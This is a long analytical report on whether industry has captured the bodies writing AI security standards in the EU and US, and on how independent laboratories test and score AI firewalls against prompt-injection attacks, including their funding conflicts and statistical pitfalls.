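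Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in their 2013 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Anyone who alleges capture has to supply:

- a defeasible model of the public interest, meaning an account of what the public needs that evidence could prove wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action by the industry, with the intent of causing the shift.

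Suppose a regulator's draft lets companies protect an email assistant either by removing its ability to send messages or by installing an AI firewall. After meeting firewall makers, the regulator drops the first option. A critic could propose that the public interest lies in having the fewest leaks for the money. This model is defeasible because data on leaks could show that the dropped option had never worked. The critic would then have to show that the new rule costs more without preventing more leaks, and that the firewall makers pushed for the change. If the regulator's own engineers had dropped the option after testing it, the firewall makers would have benefited without capturing the regulator.

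Counting the vendors on a committee cannot replace these steps. A committee with vendors in 16 of its 20 seats might still tell companies to delete data they do not need, even though that advice does not help vendors sell anything. Another might adopt a clause from its only vendor because nobody else had time to write one.

The strict test can also miss real cases. Wei and colleagues describe "cultural capture", in which officials favour the views of people they know, admire or identify with. An official might then write the rule a vendor wants without being asked, leaving little evidence of intent. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise points out that capture need not be corrupt.

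### What policy experts have noticed

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024 to study how AI companies influence American policy on general-purpose AI. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with American think tanks, advocacy groups and funders, and four with European and British think tanks.

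The experts mentioned agenda-setting most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. This means steering which problems officials discuss and which measurements they use. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10 and selective control of information in 9. Deference to high-status people and influence over the media each came up in 7. The paper lists 15 channels in all, including influence over private bodies that do regulatory work, such as auditors and standards-setters.

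These figures are counts of interviews, so they show what experts worry about, not how often companies succeed. The researchers chose interviewees partly for convenience and did not approach anyone who was then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They defend the small sample by arguing that similar studies stop getting new answers at about that size. The study also covers AI policy in general and predates every American decision discussed below.

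Most of the experts did not think American policy on general-purpose AI reflected capture, although many disliked how much influence the industry had. When they worried about capture, they mostly feared it would lead to weak rules or none, which is the opposite of Stigler's case.

The interviews also show why the public interest is hard to define. The experts named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, the next most common goal in only 7, and security in one. A narrow security rule is easier to judge than AI policy as a whole, because most people would agree that such a rule should stop attacks at a reasonable cost.

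*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, uses news articles instead of interviews. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers found 27 established patterns of corporate capture in coverage of large AI events, and compared the companies' methods with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News coverage is good evidence that companies try to influence rules, but much weaker evidence that a particular rule would otherwise have been different, which the strict test requires.

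### Who writes Europe's AI standards?

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including some used in workplaces and critical infrastructure, but leaves most of the technical detail to "harmonised standards". The European Commission, the EU's executive, requests these standards from private standards bodies and decides whether to approve them. The law presumes that a company following an approved standard meets the requirements that standard covers. In 2023 the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the AI Act. Their joint committee for this work is called JTC 21.

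Neither body publishes a list of JTC 21's members. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 people who appeared to take part. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American firms. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Huawei had four current employees each.

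The researchers found most of these people by searching LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". They added people named in other people's posts, and a few from sources such as conference profiles. Several insiders said the list looked accurate, but the researchers could not confirm every name.

The Commission says that JTC 21 has more than 200 experts, so the search missed at least 57 of them. If there were exactly 200, the share working for companies or consultancies could be anywhere from 39% (if none of the missing experts do) to 68% (if all of them do). Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online, but consultants may be more likely to mention it than civil servants are, because they find clients by advertising their expertise.

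The European Commission has given two different answers about the balance between industry and other experts. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it accepted that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. That figure came from a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025. The results are on the standards bodies' private platform, so the public cannot check how many people replied.

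The word "independents" could explain much of the difference. If the 24 consultants on Corporate Europe Observatory's list had described themselves as independents, 62% of the same 143 people would count as non-industry. Whether that description is fair depends on who pays them, and consultants on the committee do not have to declare their clients publicly.

Most of the companies identified are not specialist security vendors. The researchers found only one representative for most European companies, including those in cybersecurity. The count is therefore better evidence about large technology companies, some of which also sell security products, than about the makers of AI firewalls.

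### Where the votes are

National standards bodies, not individual experts, vote on the final standards, after agreeing a position in their own committees. The balance of interests that the US Justice Department looked for at AMTSO would therefore have to begin at national level. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the places on the French, British and Dutch committees. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society.

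A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about seeing people from seven countries raise similar points, then realising they all had the same manager. A former employee of the European consumer organisation BEUC, speaking on the record, described employees of one company supporting one another from different national delegations.

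Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations. They have to present the position their national committee agreed, even if Microsoft would prefer another, but they can still influence the discussion that produces it. Critics also objected that Microsoft had hosted a JTC 21 meeting at its Dublin office in February 2024, though providing a free meeting room is poor evidence of capture. The Commission replied that national bodies take turns to choose the venue and that a university had hosted the next meeting.

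Four organisations have a legal right to take part on behalf of small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, and the EU partly funds their work. They can't vote, but they can influence drafts, and the small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

### A fight that the companies lost

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is the best available test of whether vendors have captured JTC 21. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory of "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use it as the AI Act's quality management standard. A Microsoft employee who had edited ISO/IEC 42001 was also JTC 21's editor for the quality management work.

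The AI Act gives a clear model of the public interest because it requires companies to manage risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as risk to the organisation, so a company could weigh harm to the public against its own lost profit. Adopting the standard unchanged would have moved policy towards the industry's interest.

JTC 21's members agreed to go through the international standard line by line and depart from it where European law required, rather than adopt it unchanged. The Commission also ruled the standard unsuitable for the purpose. If companies had captured the process, they should have been able to prevent this sort of decision.

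The dispute delayed the work on quality management by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that large companies wanted delays so that the work would stay at the international level, where they have more influence. Wei and colleagues list repeated stalling in a standards committee as an example of "procedural obstruction". But companies also need the finished standards to show that they comply with the law, and a committee can take a year to resolve a real disagreement. Nobody has published evidence that would distinguish between these explanations.

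JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said many participants prefer standards "that focus on best practice rather than enforceable requirements". His remark is evidence of what companies want, but the quality management dispute shows they do not always get it.

### The unfinished cybersecurity standard

Cybersecurity is one of the ten subjects in the Commission's original request. In February 2026 the AI Act standards were still in development, and the Commission had approved none of them. A year earlier, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the scope of each standard and how the standards fitted together.

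CEN and CENELEC keep working drafts confidential until a public consultation, so outsiders cannot check before then whether the draft cybersecurity standard requires a security result or a particular product. The Commission argues that the public has no right to see minutes or contributions, because a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Commission publishes a reference to it. Outsiders can comment on the finished draft, but by then the committee may already have rejected a cheaper method without leaving a public record of who objected to it.

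The Commission will check the finished standard against criteria including whether the wording is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and whether tests are reproducible. Those checks would help prevent the disputes that vague wording caused in payment-card assessments. But none of the criteria the Commission described to the Ombudsman covers whether a clause favours one type of security product, so its reviewers could approve a clearly worded clause that favoured AI firewalls.

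Europe's telecoms standards body, ETSI, has also worked on AI security, and companies can join it directly. The European Commission left ETSI out of its request for AI Act standards, reportedly because American and Chinese companies had too much influence there. If that was the reason, the Commission saw a risk of capture and acted on it.

In 2025 ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Because they built on a British government code of practice, they are unusually easy to check for vendor influence. A researcher could compare the two documents, list what changed after companies became involved, and assess whether each change improved protection for buyers or helped vendors sell more.

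### The Ombudsman's decision

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that the Commission had not made the process transparent, inclusive or accountable enough. On 25 November 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency.

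The Ombudsman's decision favors the Commission, but it was about the Commission's own conduct, not whether companies had moved any standard away from the public interest.

### NIST's renamed consortium

NIST, the American standards agency, runs a consortium in which companies and other organisations help it develop ways to measure and test AI. It began as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and brought together more than 280 organisations, according to NIST. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* says the agency now wants it to focus on measurement, standards, innovation, investment, security and "economically beneficial adoption".

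NIST had already renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) about a year earlier, so the word "safety" is now gone from both names. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, describes CAISI as the federal body responsible for evaluating the most advanced models.

The new names may reflect what the industry wanted, but FedScoop describes the consortium's new name as part of a wider shift under President Trump. An elected president can change an agency's priorities without any company asking. Critics who call this capture would have to explain why promoting the use of AI harms the public, show that NIST now does less to protect people, and connect the change to companies' efforts. Some safety work continues under the new name, including a restarted group on chemical and biological security.

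The consortium is open to organisations that can contribute expertise, products, data or models, but not to individuals. NIST (2026) said it would choose from complete applications on a first-come, first-served basis. This stops officials from favouring particular applicants, but it does not ensure a balance between companies that sell defences and organisations that buy them.

The consortium can influence standards most directly through "zero drafts", thorough early texts that NIST passes to private standards bodies. One of the consortium's six task groups is preparing zero drafts on testing whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use. A vendor that helps with a zero draft could influence the final standard before the private committee meets, but it would have to persuade the other members and NIST.

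NIST has stricter rules than several industry groups on using membership for marketing. Members may publicly describe their role only in an approved statement, which says that NIST does not evaluate or endorse commercial products in the consortium. A vendor could not advertise its membership the way Jscrambler advertises its seat on the card council's advisory board. But NIST also asks members to submit opinion articles for clearance, so a small member that wanted to complain in one that large companies had taken over a task group would first have to show it to the agency that runs the group.

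### The framework the public cannot read

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to write a framework for reviewing advanced AI models before their release. On 4 August the White House briefed a group of companies on it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended. The administration had no plans to publish the framework.

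Participation in the framework is voluntary. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that a developer can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release, and that several groups of officials will review it. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "a risk to national security". The June order allows the government to classify the process for deciding which models qualify, and gives the decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

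Reporting suggests that the few large companies shown the secret framework did not write it, which is evidence against capture. Semafor reported on the day of the briefing that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details. They may still have influenced the framework indirectly, because officials expected it to resemble reviews in which some of the companies were already taking part.

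The administration had also just acted against Anthropic, one of the companies it briefed. In June it put export controls on the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which effectively took them off the market until Anthropic improved their security. A government under Anthropic's control would not have done that, though it could still have been open to pressure from Anthropic's rivals.

The effect on competition is unclear. The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. Smaller and open-source developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. That preference would protect established companies, much as licensing does in Stigler's theory. But the exclusion also spares open-weight developers a 30-day review. Nvidia, which was present, had launched an alliance to promote open models eight days earlier, so the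 companies there did not all want the same result.

The exclusion may be a bad policy for a different reason. Nolan points out that it leaves out Chinese open-weight models, which worry Washington most. If the aim is to find dangerous models before the public can use them, that is a large gap. It could be the result of lobbying, the difficulty of getting Chinese developers to volunteer, or an oversight, and it is not clear from the published reports which.

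None of the companies Forlini and Nolan name is mainly a security vendor, although Microsoft and Google sell security products. The reports therefore do not support the idea that firewall makers designed the reviews.

### What the public bodies can say in their defence

Public bodies depend on companies partly because companies have the people and the data. The Commission used about a dozen officials to review every draft AI standard, while JTC 21 has more than 200 experts. For earlier standards, the Commission hired the consultancy EY to help with reviews, but EY works for technology companies and has people on JTC 21. The Commission has now brought the work in-house, which removes that conflict of interest but adds to its staff's workload.

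*Law Proofing the Future* describes how officials who recognise their own ignorance turn to the companies that know most, even though those companies have a stake in the answer. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is unavoidable and useful, especially when it helps regulators understand the technology.

The Commission also rejected a proposal to apply the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21. It said that experts would then have to declare that they had no conflict of interest, which would exclude companies that make AI systems. Corporate Europe Observatory also asked for each expert's employer and each consultant's clients to be published. The Commission's objection is a good argument against a ban but a poor one against this disclosure, because publishing the information would exclude nobody.

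Many places open to civil society stay empty or inactive because taking part requires money and time. Experts usually pay for their own travel, and one non-profit participant said it took nine months just to get access to documents. The EU gives the trade union confederation ETUC an average of €366,000 a year for all its work on standards, of which AI is only a part. If a specialist costs €90,000 a year, that is enough for four people to cover every industry. The Commission's evaluation found that EU funding mostly offsets these organisations' costs, but they still struggle to take part in national and international committees, which have much of the influence.

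Karen Yeung and co-author Shaw argue that the Commission should oversee politically contested digital standards itself, as "common specifications", according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. This would make it clearer whom to blame for a bad clause. But officials would have to write texts that they now only review, and without more staff they might depend on the same companies for advice.

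The American government can reasonably defend keeping its tests secret, because developers could train their models to pass published tests, and some tests might explain how to do something dangerous. But this does not obviously justify hiding which kinds of model the framework covers, who carries out the reviews or which "trusted partners" get early access to the models. Forlini found it unclear whether national security was the reason for withholding the document.

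### The test applied to each case

| Case | Defeasible model of the public interest | Shift away from it | Action and intent by industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21's use of ISO/IEC 42001 | Met: the AI Act protects health, safety and rights | Unmet for the text, unknown for the delay | Partly met: insiders describe a push by large companies |
| AI Act cybersecurity standard | Met: the Act requires suitable protection | Unknown while the drafts are confidential | Unknown |
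| ETSI's AI security requirements | Met: the British code gives a starting point | Unknown until someone compares the texts | Unknown |
| NIST's consortium and CAISI | Unmet: critics have yet to show that promoting adoption harms the public | Unknown: the stated aims changed, but the effect is unclear | Unknown |
| US review framework of August 2026 | Met: find dangerous models before release | Unknown: leaving out open-weight models may be a gap | Unknown, with some evidence against |

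No case meets all three parts of the test. Most of the unknown entries come from missing documents, so the test is least likely to find capture in the bodies that publish least. If a committee keeps its minutes private, critics lack the evidence they need to accuse it, and it can reply that nobody has proved anything.

NIST could offer a better check with little effort by publishing each zero draft with the names and employers of the people who wrote it. Anyone could then compare that draft with the standard that a private body later adopts and see whether someone had added a clause requiring a particular product.

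## Can independent laboratories test AI defences credibly?

Drafting records can show who added a clause requiring an AI firewall, but buyers also need to know whether the firewall works. Vendors often cite a high score from an independent laboratory, meaning a testing organisation that neither sells the products it tests nor has an owner that does. Such a laboratory still needs funding, and most of the people willing to provide it care how the scores turn out.

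### Who pays for the test?

Vendors readily pay for tests because a good score helps them sell. At the British laboratory SE Labs, most testing is private. A vendor can buy a test of its own product and see the result before deciding whether to publish it, according to SE Labs' *Public and private testing*. SE Labs suggests that readers can combine several of these reports to make their own comparison. But suppose 20 vendors each buy a test, and eight products stop 97% of attacks while the other twelve stop 82%. If only the best eight vendors publish, readers will think such products typically stop 97%, when the average across all 20 is 88%.

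SE Labs is stricter about reports that compare rival products. Vendors must agree to publication before a comparison starts. SE Labs also refuses to let one vendor sponsor a comparison, because readers might wonder how many unpublished tests came before the one with the result the vendor wanted. But that doubt applies equally to reports on single products. SE Labs also funds its comparisons by selling consultancy to vendors.

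Virus Bulletin's *VB100 for vendors* sets a better rule for a certification that makers of Windows security products pay for. A test can never switch between private and public. A vendor can still rehearse with a private test, fix the faults and then enter the public programme, though buyers benefit if the fixes are genuine.

Buyers want accurate scores, so in principle they are the best people to pay for testing. Suppose a comparison costs $500,000 and would save each of 1,000 companies $2,000, or $2 million in total. Each company would still do better to let the others pay and then borrow a copy of the report.

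Under its original policy, NSS Labs, the company that sued AMTSO, made part of its money by selling subscriptions and single reports to buyers of security products. It could test a product over the maker's objection. It usually bought such products but also accepted donations from "interested parties", which could presumably include a rival. NSS Labs also sold vendors the right to advertise their results. Only vendors with good results want that right, which gives a laboratory a reason to score generously. If the right costs $40,000, a test with three impressive scores might bring in $120,000, and one with nine might bring in $360,000. The laboratory can't be too generous, though, because vendors won't pay for a badge that every product has.

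A private equity company took over NSS in 2019, and NSS closed the following year. Its founder, Vikram Phatak, bought back the assets and relaunched it in 2025. Raynovich (2025) explains in *NSS Labs Is Back! And That's a Great Thing* that testing is a difficult business because many vendors have little reason to want thorough tests published. The new NSS sells confidential tests to vendors, buyers and service providers. It also runs tests for CyberRatings.org, a non-profit that publishes results and depends on memberships, report sales and corporate donations. Phatak and two of his NSS colleagues founded CyberRatings.org and sit on its board with one independent member, so it is not much of an outside check on the company.

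Public money can also fund testing. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, receives money from the European Union, the regional government of Tyrol and the University of Innsbruck. AV-Comparatives' *Funding* calls such subsidies an important part of its income. Vendors enter its public tests for free but can pay for advice afterwards and for use of its logos. When a company or magazine commissions a test, AV-Comparatives names the client. It takes no advertising or commission on sales. But it does not say how much it receives from each source, so readers cannot tell whether taxpayers or vendors pay for most of its work.

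A laboratory's owner may have interests of its own. AV-TEST publishes its results for free and lets vendors use its certificates in their marketing for a year. Its present owner, SITS Group, bought it in February 2021, according to Mergr's *Swiss IT Security Acquires AV-TEST*. SITS Group's *Merger of German SITS-entities creates leading German Cybersecurity Solution Provider* announced that the group had merged AV-TEST with five other companies to sell "security solutions from a single source". The group's Swiss company also resells products from the security vendor Thales, according to Thales' *Swiss IT Security AG*.

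Thales is better known for encryption than for antivirus, so this does not show that AV-TEST's owner sells anything AV-TEST rates. But AV-TEST may still not meet the strict definition of an independent laboratory. It could settle the question by listing, beside each test, any vendor whose products its owner resells.

### What a sound test must measure

A test of an AI firewall should count the harmful inputs the firewall catches and the harmless ones it blocks. It should also measure the delay the firewall adds and include attacks its maker has not seen.

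False alarms matter more than most buyers would expect, because harmful inputs are usually rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is harmful, and a firewall catches 95% of harmful inputs but also blocks 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it would block 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. About 95% of its 2,093 alarms would be false.

The general formula is:

share of alarms that are wrong = (1 − p)f ÷ [(1 − p)f + pd]

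Here p is the share of inputs that are harmful, d is the share of harmful inputs the firewall catches, and f is the share of harmless inputs it blocks. Even if the firewall caught every attack, 95% of its alarms would still be false. For half its alarms to be correct, it would have to cut f from 2% to just under 0.1%. Virus Bulletin allows antivirus products a false-alarm rate of at most 0.05% in its VB100 certification. If an AI firewall met that limit, about a third of its alarms would be false, but ordinary language is probably harder to classify than computer files.

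A laboratory can make the same firewall look far better by using more harmful inputs than a company would ever receive:

| Harmful inputs out of 100,000 | Caught (95%) | Harmless inputs blocked (2%) | Share of alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 1,998 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 1,980 | 68% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 1,900 | 29% |
| 50,000 | 47,500 | 1,000 | 2% |

A test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless inputs is a sensible way to measure d and f. But the share of alarms that are wrong in the test does not apply to normal use, so a buyer should take d and f from the test and estimate p for its own company.

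The harm from a false alarm also varies. A customer who has to rephrase a question loses a few seconds. If an employee spends two minutes reviewing each alarm, the 2,093 alarms will take about 70 hours, nearly all of it wasted.

Small tests cannot measure such low error rates. If a firewall blocks none of n harmless messages, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. A perfect result on 300 messages is consistent with a rate of 1%, at which 91% of the alarms in the example would be wrong. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 messages, which must differ from one another and resemble what real users write.

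An average delay can mislead too. Suppose a firewall adds a tenth of a second to 95 messages out of 100 and four seconds to the other five. The average delay is only 0.3 seconds, but an AI agent that sends 20 messages to finish a task has a 64% chance of at least one four-second delay if the slow messages occur at random. Laboratories should therefore report the slowest cases as well as the average.

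Laboratories need to test with attacks the vendor hasn't seen, because a vendor can train its product to recognise known ones. If a laboratory shows vendors which attacks their products missed, it needs new attacks for the next round. Defences also tend to do worse against testers who adapt to them. In Cloudflare's *We tested our own WAF with frontier AI models* (2026), an adaptive tester found gaps in the company's own web firewall that a fixed test might have missed.

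### A score of 98.36%

On 23 March 2026 F5, a security vendor, advertised that its AI firewall, AI Guardrails, had blocked 98.36% of attacks (19,356 of 19,679) in a test by SecureIQLab, a laboratory in Austin, Texas (F5, 2026). F5 says on its download page for the results that it "engaged" SecureIQLab but took no part in designing or running the test.

All 19,679 inputs were attacks, and F5's announcement does not report how often AI Guardrails blocked harmless messages. Without that rate, a buyer cannot tell whether the product distinguishes attacks from harmless messages or simply blocks too much.

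F5 also described a second SecureIQLab test, which combined AI Guardrails with F5's ordinary web firewall. The web firewall stopped 19% of attacks on language models by itself and 97% with AI Guardrails added. Reporting both figures is more helpful than giving a single score, because it shows what AI Guardrails contributes. But AI Guardrails had stopped 99.33% of prompt injections in the first test, while the combination stopped only 95% in the second, so the share that got through was about seven times as large. The products' settings may have differed, but a buyer who saw only the first test's figure would have expected far fewer failures.

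Five days before this announcement, F5's *Setting the standard* (2026) criticised the lack of broadly accepted, rigorous standards for judging whether AI security controls work. That criticism was reasonable and also applies to F5's own score.

### SecureIQLab's larger test

SecureIQLab announced a broader comparison on the same day. Its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) lists 18 products that the laboratory considered, from specialists such as Lasso Security and large companies such as Google, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks. F5 is also on the list. The laboratory funds the test itself and runs it under AMTSO's standard.

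AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), the test's public register entry, gives 20 July 2026 as the publication date. SecureIQLab planned to start the main testing on 18 May, so vendors had eight weeks' notice. Its published plan only outlines the scenarios and refers readers to the laboratory for details, without stating how much the laboratory will reveal to a vendor.

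The test has 32 scenarios, of which 24 are attacks. Eight concern what users send to the AI system, thirteen what the system produces, and three the documents it looks up. The other eight scenarios use harmless messages that resemble attacks, such as security training material that mentions prompt injection, order numbers that look like passwords, and a request to summarise a long contract. These are good choices because a crude filter would probably block them.

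SecureIQLab also installs each product with its maker's recommended default settings, which prevents vendors from switching on extreme settings for the test. Its staff repeat each test case and combine automated attacks with manual ones. Vendors have two weeks to dispute their preliminary results, and any change to the scoring applies to all vendors.

The scoring is less convincing. A product gets 100% for an attack that it blocks and records, 75% for one it blocks without recording, 25% for one it records but lets through, and nothing otherwise. Suppose Product A blocks and records 70 attacks out of 100 and misses the other 30. Product B blocks and records 60, and records the other 40 but lets them through. Both score 70%, although B lets through 40 attacks and A only 30.

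The published scoring tables also have no row for harmless messages. SecureIQLab promises to analyse false alarms, but a vendor cannot work out in advance how much they will lower its score. Nor can it work out the effect of delay. The laboratory measures delay, but the six categories in its operational score cover matters such as installation and administration, not speed. A buyer should therefore look beyond the overall scores to the separate figures for false alarms and delay, and check how many messages each figure is based on.

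SecureIQLab takes its attack categories from OWASP's list of risks for language models. Four of OWASP's early sponsors, Palo Alto Networks, Lakera, Prompt Security and Lasso Security, have products on the laboratory's shortlist. Their sponsorship came too late to shape the list of risks. But the laboratory is independent only in its scoring, and a threat that OWASP's contributors overlooked could also be missing from the test.

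A comparison of firewalls also can't show whether a company needs one. SecureIQLab could test this by including an AI system with no firewall and very few permissions. If that system leaked no more than the protected ones, many buyers could avoid the cost of a firewall.

### Can a vendor hide a bad score?

SecureIQLab accepts only three reasons for withdrawing from the test: the product is outside the test's scope, it is unavailable to ordinary customers, or the laboratory decides that publishing the result would not serve the public interest. The last reason is vague, and a vendor can apply to withdraw until the end of the dispute period, when it already knows its preliminary score. If SecureIQLab agrees, the report will list the product as "Tested, not published".

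That label at least tells readers that a result exists. SecureIQLab's *2024 Cloud WAAP CyberRisk Comparative Validation Report v3.0* (2024), on web firewalls, printed "Contact SecureIQLab" in place of scores for Akamai and Fastly. A year later Akamai came first, and an advertisement for SecureIQLab's *2025 Cloud WAAP CyberRisk Comparative Vendor Report* claimed that Akamai had beaten Amazon's product by 109%. The missing 2024 score may have an innocent explanation, and Akamai may have improved its product, but the public saw only the winning score.

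SecureIQLab does publish results that embarrass vendors. It announced that its self-funded 2025 test of cloud firewalls had found a gap of 62 percentage points between the best and worst of 12 vendors. A laboratory that wanted to please every vendor would not have published that. Palo Alto Networks, which did well, used the test in an advertisement, *SECUREIQLAB REPORT*, under the line "Palo Alto Networks dominates testing".

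The laboratory earns part of its income from such advertisements, since vendors who have seen their results can buy the right to use them in marketing. According to SecureIQLab's *The Services We Offer*, comparative tests are free, while confidential research and other validation work cost money. The laboratory also claims there that vendors have seen "a tenfold increase in their overall brand value" from working with it. A company that promises to improve vendors' reputations has a conflict of interest when it also compares them.

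SecureIQLab's plan says that no vendor's participation will influence the scores. Its conflict-of-interest statement is narrower and declares no known conflict "related to the selection of vendors". The statement does not mention F5, which had recently hired the laboratory to test an AI firewall. The plan would be more persuasive if it listed every shortlisted vendor that had paid SecureIQLab in the past two years and what each had paid for.

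AMTSO's oversight helps mainly with procedure, and SecureIQLab has a director on AMTSO's board. The signed attestations in the plan carry the ID number of the laboratory's earlier cloud firewall test, probably because someone reused a form. The error is harmless, but it shows why readers should check the substance of a test themselves.

### A rival with hidden attacks

NSS Labs is developing a competing test. In March, NSS Labs (2026) described AI firewalls as products that had not yet been independently tested, on the same day that F5 advertised its score. In April, NSS Labs (2026) published a method with eight areas and hundreds of thousands of attack variations. It covers mistaken blocks and speed as well as attacks, and vendors do not see all the test cases in advance. Buchsbaum and colleagues also proposed keeping test cases from vendors, but they would use cryptography, while NSS relies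 on ordinary secrecy.

NSS's rules also limit each product's test to the features that its maker has publicly documented. This is fair to specialised products, but a vendor could avoid a difficult test by documenting less. Each product's report would need to show clearly what NSS left out of the test.

NSS Labs also has conflicts of interest. Its *Testing for Security Vendors* offers vendors data to "support marketing claims". NSS Labs (2026) announced that it had developed two papers on AI security with Amazon, Microsoft and F5, which all sell defences for AI systems. Keysight, the lead partner for the firewall test, sells testing equipment and so gains if companies decide they need more tests. Having two laboratories with different methods is still useful, because if SecureIQLab and NSS Labs tested the same version of a product and one found far more wrongful blocks than the other, buyers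 would know to ask why.

### How MITRE's tests became advertisements

A non-profit tester does not remove the problem. MITRE, an American non-profit, has tested security products since 2019 by imitating real attackers. It publishes detailed results without ranking the products, so that buyers can choose according to their needs.

Vendors soon began ranking the products themselves. Suppose Product A detects every step of an attack but raises 5,000 alerts, Product B detects 95% of the steps with 50 alerts, and Product C detects 90% but spots the attacker earliest. Each maker can truthfully advertise that it came first by some measure, and most buyers will not read the data behind the claims.

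After the 2024 round, Viscusi's *SentinelOne Excels in 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* reported that the vendor SentinelOne had achieved 100% detection and shown its "dominance" for the fifth year. Palo Alto Networks also claimed 100% detection in the two rounds before 2025. A Forrester analyst told SecurityWeek that a vendor claiming 100% was probably doing at least one of several things, such as showing only flattering results or using settings unrealistic for a real company.

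The number of vendors taking part in MITRE's evaluations has also fallen, from 30 in 2022 to 29, then 19, then 11 in 2025, according to Techzine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* reported that Microsoft withdrew in June from the 2025 round, and that SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks confirmed in September that they would not take part.

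All three companies gave similar reasons. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft’s participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, said Microsoft wanted to focus on its internal security programme and new products. SentinelOne also cited its product and engineering work, and Palo Alto Networks said it was changing how it used its engineering and testing staff. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* broadly accepted this explanation and added market and economic conditions as further reasons.

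The explanation is plausible, since preparing for a test takes skilled people away from other work. But a vendor that has already advertised 100% has little to gain from another round and much to lose. The 2025 round was also less predictable, because it included an attack on cloud systems for the first time, according to MITRE (2025). The companies left before MITRE published any results, so they were not hiding scores they had already received.

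Palo Alto Networks had joined the new programme at SE Labs by September 2026, so it was evidently still willing to spend time on outside tests. Vendors can choose among testers, and a tester that relies on voluntary participation may lose vendors if it makes its tests harder or its results easier to compare.

MITRE could limit misleading advertisements without naming a winner. It could publish one short table listing the attacks each product missed, the false alarms it raised and any settings the vendor changed. It could then require vendors that advertise a result to include their product's full row.

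### Government laboratories

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, have an advantage over all these testers because they earn nothing from vendors' sales. If they found that an AI firewall did not work, they could say so without losing a customer or a logo fee. Government security agencies can also give them information about real attacks that a commercial laboratory might never see.

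Government evaluators have other interests. The British institute belongs to the technology ministry, which wants the country's AI industry to grow, and CAISI belongs to NIST, which now promotes the adoption of AI. A minister may not welcome a report that frightens investors. These pressures are weaker than those created by direct payment from the company under test, and a published rule letting the evaluators release results without a minister's approval would reduce them further.

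Access is a bigger difficulty. Both bodies mainly evaluate AI developers' models and their built-in safeguards, and they depend on the developers' cooperation to test unreleased or closed models. A developer can choose which version to share, how long evaluators can have it and how much to tell them about its defences. Evaluators who publish a damaging report may find it harder to get the next model. The developers who volunteer may also be the most careful, so their results would make the industry look safer than it is.

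The American review framework gives officials at most 30 days with a model before its release. SecureIQLab set aside five weeks for its main round of attacks on AI firewalls and another four for disputes and retests. Government evaluators with less time may have to skip the repeated trials needed to tell a real weakness from a chance failure.

Secrecy can further reduce what the public learns, although a buyer needs only the error rates and the test conditions. Publishing those would let a hospital compare two AI systems without revealing how to break into them.

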